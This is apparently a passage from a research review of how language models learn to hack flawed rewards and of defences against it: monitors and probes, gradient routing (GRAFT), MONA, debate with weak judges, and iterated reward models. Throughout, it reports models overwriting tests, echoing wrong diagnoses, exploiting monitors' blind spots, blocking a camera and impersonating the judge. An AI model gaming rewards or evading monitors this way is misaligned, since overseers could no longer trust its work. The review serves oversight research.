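To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward reached with each proxy closely followed √log M. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Returns therefore diminished sharply, but the exact form remains uncertain. The researchers found each peak by measuring the true reward, which developers normally can't do. They also selected or reweighted existing responses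 instead of training a policy, and used no human preferences.

### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong and colleagues studied the same problem with monitors, which correct an existing reward instead of supplying all of it. Two of their tasks were described earlier, the programming problems with tests that the model could overwrite and the biographies in which the number of facts counted double. In the third, the model answered patients' medical questions. Each patient ended the question by suggesting a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model received a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. Correct answers always received a higher reward, but the model still learned to repeat the patients' diagnoses.

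The researchers trained Qwen3-4B ten times in each condition, with the data in a different order each time. Training lasted 400 steps, or 200 for the biographies. They compared the monitored models with three others:

- the model before training
- a model trained with the loophole closed
- a model trained with the loophole and no monitor, which is the unaided signal

They also simulated monitors by reversing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The two real monitors had no access to the true labels. One was a judge, the much larger language model Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole. The other was a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception. On sample responses from the programming task, the judge was 86% accurate and the probe 76%.

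### Random errors did less harm than real ones

In the programming task, most runs still ended in hacking when either real monitor, the judge or the probe, applied a penalty. With the judge, the trained model solved 12.7% of the test problems once the loophole was closed, slightly more than before training but far fewer than the model trained without the loophole. With the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before training.

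The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate, both at preventing hacking and at improving performance. The models learned to exploit the real monitors' systematic errors, but they could not learn to exploit the simulated errors, which were random. If only accuracy mattered, a judge with 86% accuracy should have done clearly better than a monitor with 70% accuracy, under which a hack is still worth more than an honest attempt by the arithmetic in the first section. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's robustness may matter more than its accuracy before training.

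Accuracy before training also did not predict which judges would work well in training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were 85.2% and 85.7% accurate on the sample responses, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B, and they hacked less often. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although the study compared only four judges. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

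A developer who checks the trained model with a second judge may still miss the problem. In three runs that used Qwen3 235B as the monitor, its accuracy fell by 43%. The other three judges were not used in those runs, but their accuracy on the same responses was also 30% to 34% lower, so the judges evidently shared some weaknesses.

The researchers had more success with a probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs of the same task. It suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones, but training still made it less reliable in the new runs. A very sensitive probe, which at first flagged about 60% of all responses, also became less reliable during training. The model never started hacking in that run, but afterwards the probe caught only 48% of a set of known hacks, down from 89% before the run. A correction can therefore appear to work while it damages the overseer that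 developers would need to catch later hacks.

### How strong should the penalty be?

The simple penalty example kept the monitor's flagging rates fixed. In a real run, a larger penalty also gives the model more to gain from learning where the monitor makes mistakes.

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the share of responses flagged, and whether the penalty was fixed or proportional to the monitor's score. When penalties were small or infrequent, the model kept hacking and incurred them. As penalties made up more of the reward, fewer runs ended in hacking (a correlation of −0.65). But stronger penalties also led the model to exploit the probes' errors more.

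The strongest setting was a proportional penalty of up to twice the reward for a correct program. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems. The average penalty had become nearly as large as that reward, so avoiding the monitor mattered about as much as solving the problem. Such collapses were rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 training runs.

### Easier problems

Another way to make hacking less attractive is to raise the reward for honest work. Wong and colleagues did this by choosing easier programming problems. The untrained model solved 20% of the standard set, 38% of a medium set and 49% of an easy set. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Across monitored and unmonitored runs, hacking started about 70 steps later with the easy problems, and the final models scored about four percentage points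 higher on the same test.

When the researchers extended the runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps, the results barely changed, so the easy problems didn't merely postpone the hacking. Training on easy problems improves the uncorrected reward itself and needs no overseer, but it requires problems that the model can often solve and still learn from.

### The medical and biography tasks

The researchers then combined these lessons. They made the monitors flag more responses, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. With the probes, they dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them. The table shows the change in the hacking rate, in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor.

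| Task | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | −22.4 | −23.2 |
| Biographies | −9 | −86.2 |

In the medical task, the improved probe and the improved judge both reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The original probe had not reduced it at all. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the improved probe but did not fall with the improved judge.

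The medical probe is another case where accuracy was a poor guide to how well a probe worked. Lowering its threshold raised the share of hacks it flagged from 18% to 75%, and the share of other responses it flagged from 10% to 48%. The probe worked much better at the lower threshold, although its accuracy barely changed, from 62% to 61%. J, the difference between the two flagging rates, rose from 0.08 to 0.27.

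In the biography task, the improved judge stopped the hacking, but the probe did not. The probe had detected 68% of hacks in earlier tests but detected only about 30% of those that emerged in training. The improved judge also lowered the intended reward, as described in the first section.

Wong and colleagues stress that no intervention fully removed hacking without affecting performance. The medical judge came closest. They tested a single small model on loopholes they knew in advance, which let them label every hack and tune the monitors. Developers who don't know the loophole would have a harder time.

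### Dropping flagged responses

Penalizing flagged responses rewards the model for avoiding detection, and dropping them instead removes some of that incentive. In the programming task, dropping them completely prevented training from making the probes less effective. But hacks that the probes had missed from the start still earned full reward, and the model learned those. When judges were the monitors, dropping flagged responses had no advantage over penalizing them.

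Penalizing flagged responses or dropping them from training isn't enough, because the policy still moves towards hacks that the monitor misses. Suppose honest attempts earn 0.5 on average and two kinds of hack each earn 1.0. The monitor catches every hack of the first kind and none of the second. A penalty of 1.0 reduces the first kind's reward to 0, while dropping flagged responses removes the first kind from the comparison. With either method, the second kind still earns 1.0, which is 0.5 more than the average honest attempt.

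### Confining what the model learns from hacks

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the monitor differently. Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn the hacks but is designed to confine them to a removable part of the network.

The method adds two small sets of new parameters, called adapters, to a language model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The "retain" adapter is meant to hold the wanted skills and the "forget" adapter the unwanted ones. Both are active while the model attempts the flawed task. The monitor's verdict only determines which adapter learns from each response and never changes the reward.

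| Response | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | normal | normal |
| Flagged | none | doubled |
| From a separate task without loopholes | normal | none (switched off) |

The doubling makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly than other behaviour, and the monitor would again act as a kind of reward. The separate task gives the model practice without the forget adapter, which the developers delete after training.

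Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return the code that checked its answer. It could cheat in three ways, and the monitor caught every case of one and no cases of the other two. Without correction, the model cheated in most responses. With a penalty, it completely stopped using the detectable cheat but used another in about 26% of responses, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest.

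With GRAFT, the complete model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of its responses. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the model cheated 1.6% of the time overall, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the share of problems solved rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. The benefit came from the monitor's routing of the updates, not just from deleting an adapter, because when both adapters learned from every response and the researchers then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

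It is less obvious why GRAFT also prevents hacks that the monitor misses, since these still update the retain adapter. The researchers offer three explanations:

- **Less exploration.** A model that already earns full reward with a detectable hack has little to gain from finding another, so undetectable hacks rarely appear in training.
- **Smaller updates.** If the forget adapter already makes undetectable hacks likely, rewarding one of them changes the model less.
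- **Absorption.** An undetected hack may mostly strengthen features that the forget adapter already contains.

The first explanation fits the arithmetic game, where the undetectable cheats never spread. It can't explain every result, because in some of the six smaller tasks undetectable hacks appeared throughout training and GRAFT still removed most of them. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for the other two explanations as limited.

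In those smaller tasks, which used a model with 135 million parameters, penalties and dropping both led to high rates of undetectable hacking. GRAFT produced the least hacking, but its models often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty. Some useful skills may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. GRAFT can also fail if the complete model hacks on every attempt, because there are then no honest responses to learn from.

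In a further experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then tested the resulting models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods had low hacking rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

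These results are promising, but Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties fail, and didn't measure how common such tasks are. The monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with fixed blind spots. They haven't tested GRAFT with a language model as the judge, the kind of monitor developers would probably use.

### Optimising one step at a time

Some hacks need several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect an undeserved reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for the first step, even if the overseer can't recognise it as part of a hack. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It changes what training maximises at each step:

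- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected rewards at all later steps
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer bases its approval on a forecast of how useful an action will be, without seeing the consequences. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer expects each step to help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. But it does have an incentive to influence its current approval, so it may still learn to make a bad action look good.

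In the first MONA experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. An overseer also rewarded the tests if they were valid and correct, but didn't check whether they were thorough. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn 1.0 from the overseer, and that the later program passes all of the easy tests but only half of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from both steps, which gives 2.0 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA counts only the overseer's reward when training the first step, and because that reward is 1.0 for both kinds of test, it doesn't favour easy ones.

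The real results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. Ordinary training led to easy tests and a high measured reward, but the programs did badly on separate high-quality tests. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its programs were better. Both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement came from the shorter horizon, not from a better-informed overseer.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model's decisions came to depend on nationality without triggering the monitor. With MONA they did not, and the model reached about the best score possible without that information. The monitor seems to have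 mattered little, since the results were much the same in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

The third experiment was a small grid world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the episode. But the agent could block the camera first, then push in a second box and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent did the intended task, while agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts noisier, the agent had to optimise over somewhat more steps to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which the agent completed the task without learning the hack.

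### What the approval can depend on

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using its result as the approval. The model in training learned to influence the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

This conflicts with RLHS, which shows evaluators an answer's simulated consequences before they rate it. Such ratings can expose false statements, but they also reward any action whose outcome looks good, including tampering with the evidence. Outcomes are therefore more useful when the agent can't affect how the overseer observes them. Farquhar and colleagues expect that relying on forecasts, and using other methods against misleading single answers, will be safer for future superhuman systems.

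The forecasts can come from different sources. The safest is an overseer who approves only steps that would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent most. An overseer who predicts how useful a step will be to the agent, as in the main experiments, allows more strategies. Delegating the forecast to a prediction market would allow even more strategies, but traders might notice a hidden reference to nationality, correctly predict a high reward and raise the approval without telling anyone why.

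A learned overseer could also provide the forecasts. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the grid world. In the data from the original experiments with neural networks, ordinary agents hacked in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA agents with exact approval never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with classifiers that predicted intended and hacked behaviour. The best agent never hacked either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, so the low figure may reflect too little training instead of poor approval. Because this agent rarely achieved anything, the absence of hacking is also little evidence that the approval would prevent hacking in a more capable agent.

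Even with good approval, MONA can limit what an agent learns. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't foresee its value would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Because the reward for winning at Go is exactly right, this restriction would have no benefit there. With a flawed reward, it also blocks harmful strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose hacks people can no longer reliably detect. For the systems of early 2025, they thought it better to detect and fix hacks directly than to use MONA.

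MONA also can't correct a mistake that the overseer makes about a single step. If the overseer rewards a medical model for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the model earns that reward immediately, so shortening the horizon doesn't help. The overseer has to judge the answer more accurately, perhaps with help from a second model that argues against the answer.

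## Does an opposing critic make a weak judge's corrections more reliable?

A second model that argues against an answer only has to show the judge a flaw the judge would otherwise miss, without settling whether the answer is right. Several research groups have tested whether such a critic makes a weak judge a better source of reward. The baseline in these experiments is the judge's verdict without the critic's argument.

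### The debate game

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two equally capable models argue before a weaker judge, which can be a person or another model, and training rewards each debater for winning. In the version most relevant here, a solver answers a question and a critic attacks the answer. If the judge accepts the answer with probability r, the solver receives a reward of r and the critic receives 1 − r.

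An opposing critic could help if checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. A judge who can't follow a 40-line proof may still be able to confirm that line 23 divides by zero. Debate could also help with the cat pictures in the informed oversight problem, where a short proof can reveal a hidden message but no short proof can rule one out. A critic rewarded for exposing messages has the easier side of the argument. If a capable critic finds no message, that is some evidence that there isn't one.

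The critic gains whenever the judge rejects an answer, so it will attack correct answers too. The reward can still be useful, because the solver learns from J, the measure of signal strength used earlier, which is the difference between the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. The numbers in this table are made up.

| | Correct answers accepted | Persuasive wrong answers accepted | J |
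|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90% | 95% | −0.05 |
| Critic, with a judge that checks its claims | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Critic that misleads the judge about most correct answers | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Critic that always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With the judge alone, training favours the persuasive wrong answer. A critic can reverse this even if it also persuades the judge to reject some correct answers. In the third row, the judge rejects 70% of correct answers, but the solver still gets more reward on average for correct answers than for wrong ones. If the critic always persuades the judge to reject the answer, the reward no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

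### Training with and without a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems similar to those in a competition for American school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and solved about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

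In the baseline, the judge read the solver's answer and decided whether it was correct. In debate, the judge also read a critique and, in a longer version, the solver's rebuttal. A fourth setup replaced the judge with the known answers, to show roughly how well the policy could do. The other runs used those answers only for measurement. One policy played both solver and critic, with different prompts, and training updated it in both roles. The judge gave eight verdicts on each answer, and the solver's reward was the share that were favorable.

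The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they have no relation to it. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of them along with 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.53. If the solver learns to write more convincingly, the judge might accept 68 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. The average reward then rises from 0.75 to 0.92 and the coefficient falls to 0.29, although still only 70 answers are correct.

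The runs with the judge alone followed this pattern, except that accuracy eventually fell too. With a critic, the reward rose less and the judge's agreement with the truth held steady for much longer.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | declined |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | stayed close to the peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | levelled off |

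The critic therefore added 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7, or about 45% of the gap. This figure is rough because only one run used the known answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The absence of a later decline with the critic matters more, because a run can stop too late and lose little. The researchers found each peak by checking the answers, but a developer who could do that would train on the answers directly. Without the answers, a developer sees only a reward that keeps rising, and so has no reason to stop the unaided judge's run at its 72.6% peak.

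Debate also took longer to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate by three-quarters to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

### What the solver learned to do

The solvers trained on the judge alone learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in their answers. About 90% of responses did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers that faced a critic did not learn to impersonate the judge or a critic, although they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

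Kenton and colleagues think the judge's reward carried over to new problems so well because a fake verdict can be added to an answer to any problem, whereas each mathematical skill helps with only some. In runs on a fifth of the data, the gap between training problems and new ones widened much more for training on the known answers than for training on the judge, so learning to fool the judge seems to generalise more easily than learning mathematics.

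Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two answers instead of assessing one, the solver learned to hack the judge faster. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner.

Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. Accuracy still recovered during training to about its usual peak, both with and without a critic. A prompt is easy to unlearn, so this is weak evidence about a model with a settled habit of deceiving its overseer.

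### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The judge and solver both maintained their performance best with a critic and a rebuttal, less well with a critic alone, and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, training on the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy achieved with the normal judge and a critic. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, apparently because its performance was already stable.

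The weakened judge with a rebuttal agreed less with the truth at the start than the normal judge with a critic, but its agreement declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. Wong and colleagues similarly concluded that their monitors' accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well they worked.

The critic invented quotations from the solver's answer and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The solver responded with accusations, using capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical detail when it saw both sides' arguments.

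### When the critic fools the judge

Training optimises the critic against the judge as well, so the critic can learn to exploit it. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. This is close to the last row of the made-up table. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in such runs.

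Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. With the 150-word limit, the critic started using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy stayed stable. A tighter limit, however, may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. The researchers believe debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They could tell that their limits worked because they knew the correct answers. Without those answers, a developer would have much less evidence for choosing a limit.

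Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that it mostly doesn't matter if the critic lies, because developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard everything else. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. It would also be hard to make the critic honest by instructing it. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it received more reward for objecting.

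According to Kenton and colleagues, a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and did so more as training went on. The third row of the made-up table shows how both can happen at once. A judge that rejects most correct answers still gives the solver a useful training signal if it rejects wrong answers even more often.

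Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of its problems and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues interpret that limit as a way to make room for improvement. Their own experiments used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all of the policy's parameters. The groups also emphasise different measures. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's agreement with the truth. By that definition, the critic in Wells and colleagues' study caused reward hacking while the solver improved. For a developer who keeps only the solver, the accuracy of its answers is the better measure. A fall in the judge's agreement is still a warning, because a critic that beats the judge more and more often may end up winning every time.

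A further experiment suggests that the judge limits what debate can achieve. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the known answers while keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned to classify answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change through argument.

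### When a critic has something to add

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics without any training. They measured how well a judge told correct answers from wrong ones on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The score, macro-F1, averages performance on correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The baseline was consultancy, in which the solver argues for its own answer unopposed. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had done its own checking.

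| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

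In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. Because the stronger critic and the checking occurred in the same pairs, we can't tell from this experiment which matters more. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

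The pairs in which the critic helped differed from the others in the critic's lead over the judge. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that wasn't enough on its own.

Where critics helped, they mainly helped the judges reject wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers rejected barely changed. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, since exploitable false positives caused most of the harm in the experiments with faulty verifiers. A single critique provided nearly all of the gain, and rebuttals made no measurable difference.

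These results come from testing a judge at one point in time, on answers that no one had optimised to fool it. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the policy began with no clear advantage over the judge but gained one as it learned, and its answers became harder to judge. A critic that adds nothing at the start might therefore become useful later. Training may also teach a critic that was helpful at first to mislead the judge.

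Arcadia Alignment, a research group, generated 50 answers to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each answer, then simulated training by picking the answers and critiques that did best with the judge. On programming problems, picking answers by the judge's verdict alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this drop. But picking the strongest critiques worked about as well as using ordinary ones. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

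That seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which adding a critic that did not learn worked no better than using the judge alone. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The results may differ because picking among existing answers to a single problem can't uncover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, a limit of its method that Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. A fixed critic may be enough until the solver finds such a trick.

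An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and assigned each debater an answer to defend. It measured success by the judge's accuracy, so it didn't show whether a model trained this way would produce better answers of its own.

### Human judges with model assistance

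The most recent controlled study with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, then chose again after a debate or a single adviser's argument. Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

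Guessing would give 50%, so the people who read debates started below chance, which left them more room to improve, and ended only modestly above it. Groups did better, and their accuracy under weighted voting rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The format also differed from that of Kenton and colleagues because both sides defended a statement, so neither was purely a critic.

Debate was less dependable when language models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. A weak judge may find an argument between two capable models hard to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two models worked through their disagreement together instead of debating. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, but two stronger judges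 did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

In earlier work, OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries and used them to assist human evaluators, out of concern that models would learn to produce work with errors that people systematically miss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended this to computer code. They paid contractors to hide bugs in programs and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than reviewers with a median of five years' experience in Python, who spent about 50 minutes on each program.

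CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Reviewers working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and helped mainly by filtering out its false alarms.

Other attempts to assist people have done less well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies, one in which people received opposing arguments and one in which a model guided them on what to research. Neither kind of help was better overall than letting people consult a model freely.

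In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues studied why assistance often helps people less than expected. On questions where a model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But it rose 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. People had mostly learned to adopt good suggestions. An overseer needs to recognize bad ones, because a correction is useful only where the model is wrong.

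In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and a model that searched the web checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by a language model. The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's judgments for only those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

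Showing people the evidence the model had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%. Showing them the model's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to trust it too much. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the assistance that had pushed them towards a verdict began to make them less accurate.

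## Does updating the overseer during training keep its corrections useful?

In the debate experiments, the critic learned during training but the judge stayed the same. Developers can also retrain the judge. A learned overseer starts with examples collected before training, and the policy soon produces behaviour unlike any of them. Fresh judgments of the policy's current behaviour can supply the missing examples. But because the policy produces that behaviour, it also influences what its overseer learns.

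### Why a fixed overseer goes out of date

A fixed reward model can quickly become useless. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator needed only a few hundred updates to start producing videos that its reward model couldn't score accurately. These videos all ended up with high scores, regardless of quality.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared updated reward models with the original one. They trained a small language model against a reward model, collected comparisons of its new responses to 1,000 prompts, retrained the reward model and repeated the cycle for four rounds. A much larger reward model supplied the labels and served as the ground truth. With the original reward model, the ground-truth reward became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, but it stayed positive even at high divergences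 with the fourth round's updated reward models.

Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. But those trained only on the latest round also did much better than the original, which was trained on the same amount of data, so the improvement did not come only from having more labels. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, updating the reward model did not reliably fix a policy that had already gone wrong. The best runs restarted from the initial policy in every round. When runs continued from the latest policy instead, the average ground-truth reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

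### The policy as a source of training data

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes the risk of learning a reward while maximising it. Suppose a robot asks its owner whether to cook or tidy up, and the owner usually agrees with whatever the robot suggests, so the robot can earn more reward by suggesting the easier task. The paper calls a learning process uninfluenceable if what it learns depends only on the environment and not on the agent's actions. If the agent can steer the process towards a reward it prefers, it may choose actions that are certain to lower its reward under every goal it is considering.

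A language model can influence its reward model without misleading anyone, because its responses determine which examples receive labels. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a game between a leader and a follower. The policy is the leader and chooses how to respond. The reward model is the follower and learns from labels on those responses. The policy's reward then depends on the retrained reward model, so a change in the policy has two effects:

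total effect = change in reward with the reward model fixed + change in reward from retraining the reward model

Standard training methods use only the first effect. Gauthier and colleagues call the other one parameter steering, and show that including it is equivalent to training on a different reward:

effective reward(y) = r(y) + g · I(y)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for response y. I(y) is the direction the reward model's parameters would shift if y had slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction that raises the average score of the policy's responses fastest. The product of I(y) and g is positive if giving y more weight would raise that average score, and negative if it would lower it.

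Without this term, the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. The reward model then learns mostly from those responses. By the time it has corrected their scores, the policy may have moved on to others that the reward model also overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

The derivation assumes the reward model's training has a single best solution. That assumption failed at all 81 points where the researchers checked it during a run with a small neural network.

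### Adding the missing term

The remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the steering term to the reward. The exact term takes too much computation for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues consider only how training on a response would change the score of that same response. If U(y) is the response's true value, the corrected score is

r(y) − k × (r(y) − U(y))

where k depends on the chosen strength of the correction and on how far one training step moves the score. With k = 0.6, three made-up responses would receive:

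| Response | Reward model's score | True value | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident bluff | 7 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Sound answer | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Underrated answer | 4 | 6 | 5.2 |

The correction puts the three responses in the right order, but it uses their true values to do so. At k = 1, the corrected score would equal the true value. A developer who knew U could train on it directly.

Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a lookahead version, which replaces the unknown error with the latest change in the reward model's scores. If the last update lowered a response's score, the method treats the response as overrated and lowers its reward further. The policy needs no extra labels to choose a response, but updating the reward model still requires them.

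*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns about agents that exploit their influence on learning, while Gauthier and colleagues want the policy to take that influence into account. Their setting differs because the labels are truthful, so more training on an overrated response lowers its score. If human raters preferred the confident bluff, an update would raise its score, and the lookahead method would treat the rise as a sign that the bluff had been underrated.

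### Tests of foresighted training

In the simplest simulated test, the policy chose 50 numbers, of which only three affected the true value. The reward model was a weighted sum, so it could not represent a true value that peaked at one point and fell away on every side. Under standard iterative training, the policy increasingly exploited the 47 irrelevant numbers, and the true value dropped. With the correction, the policy came close to the best choice.

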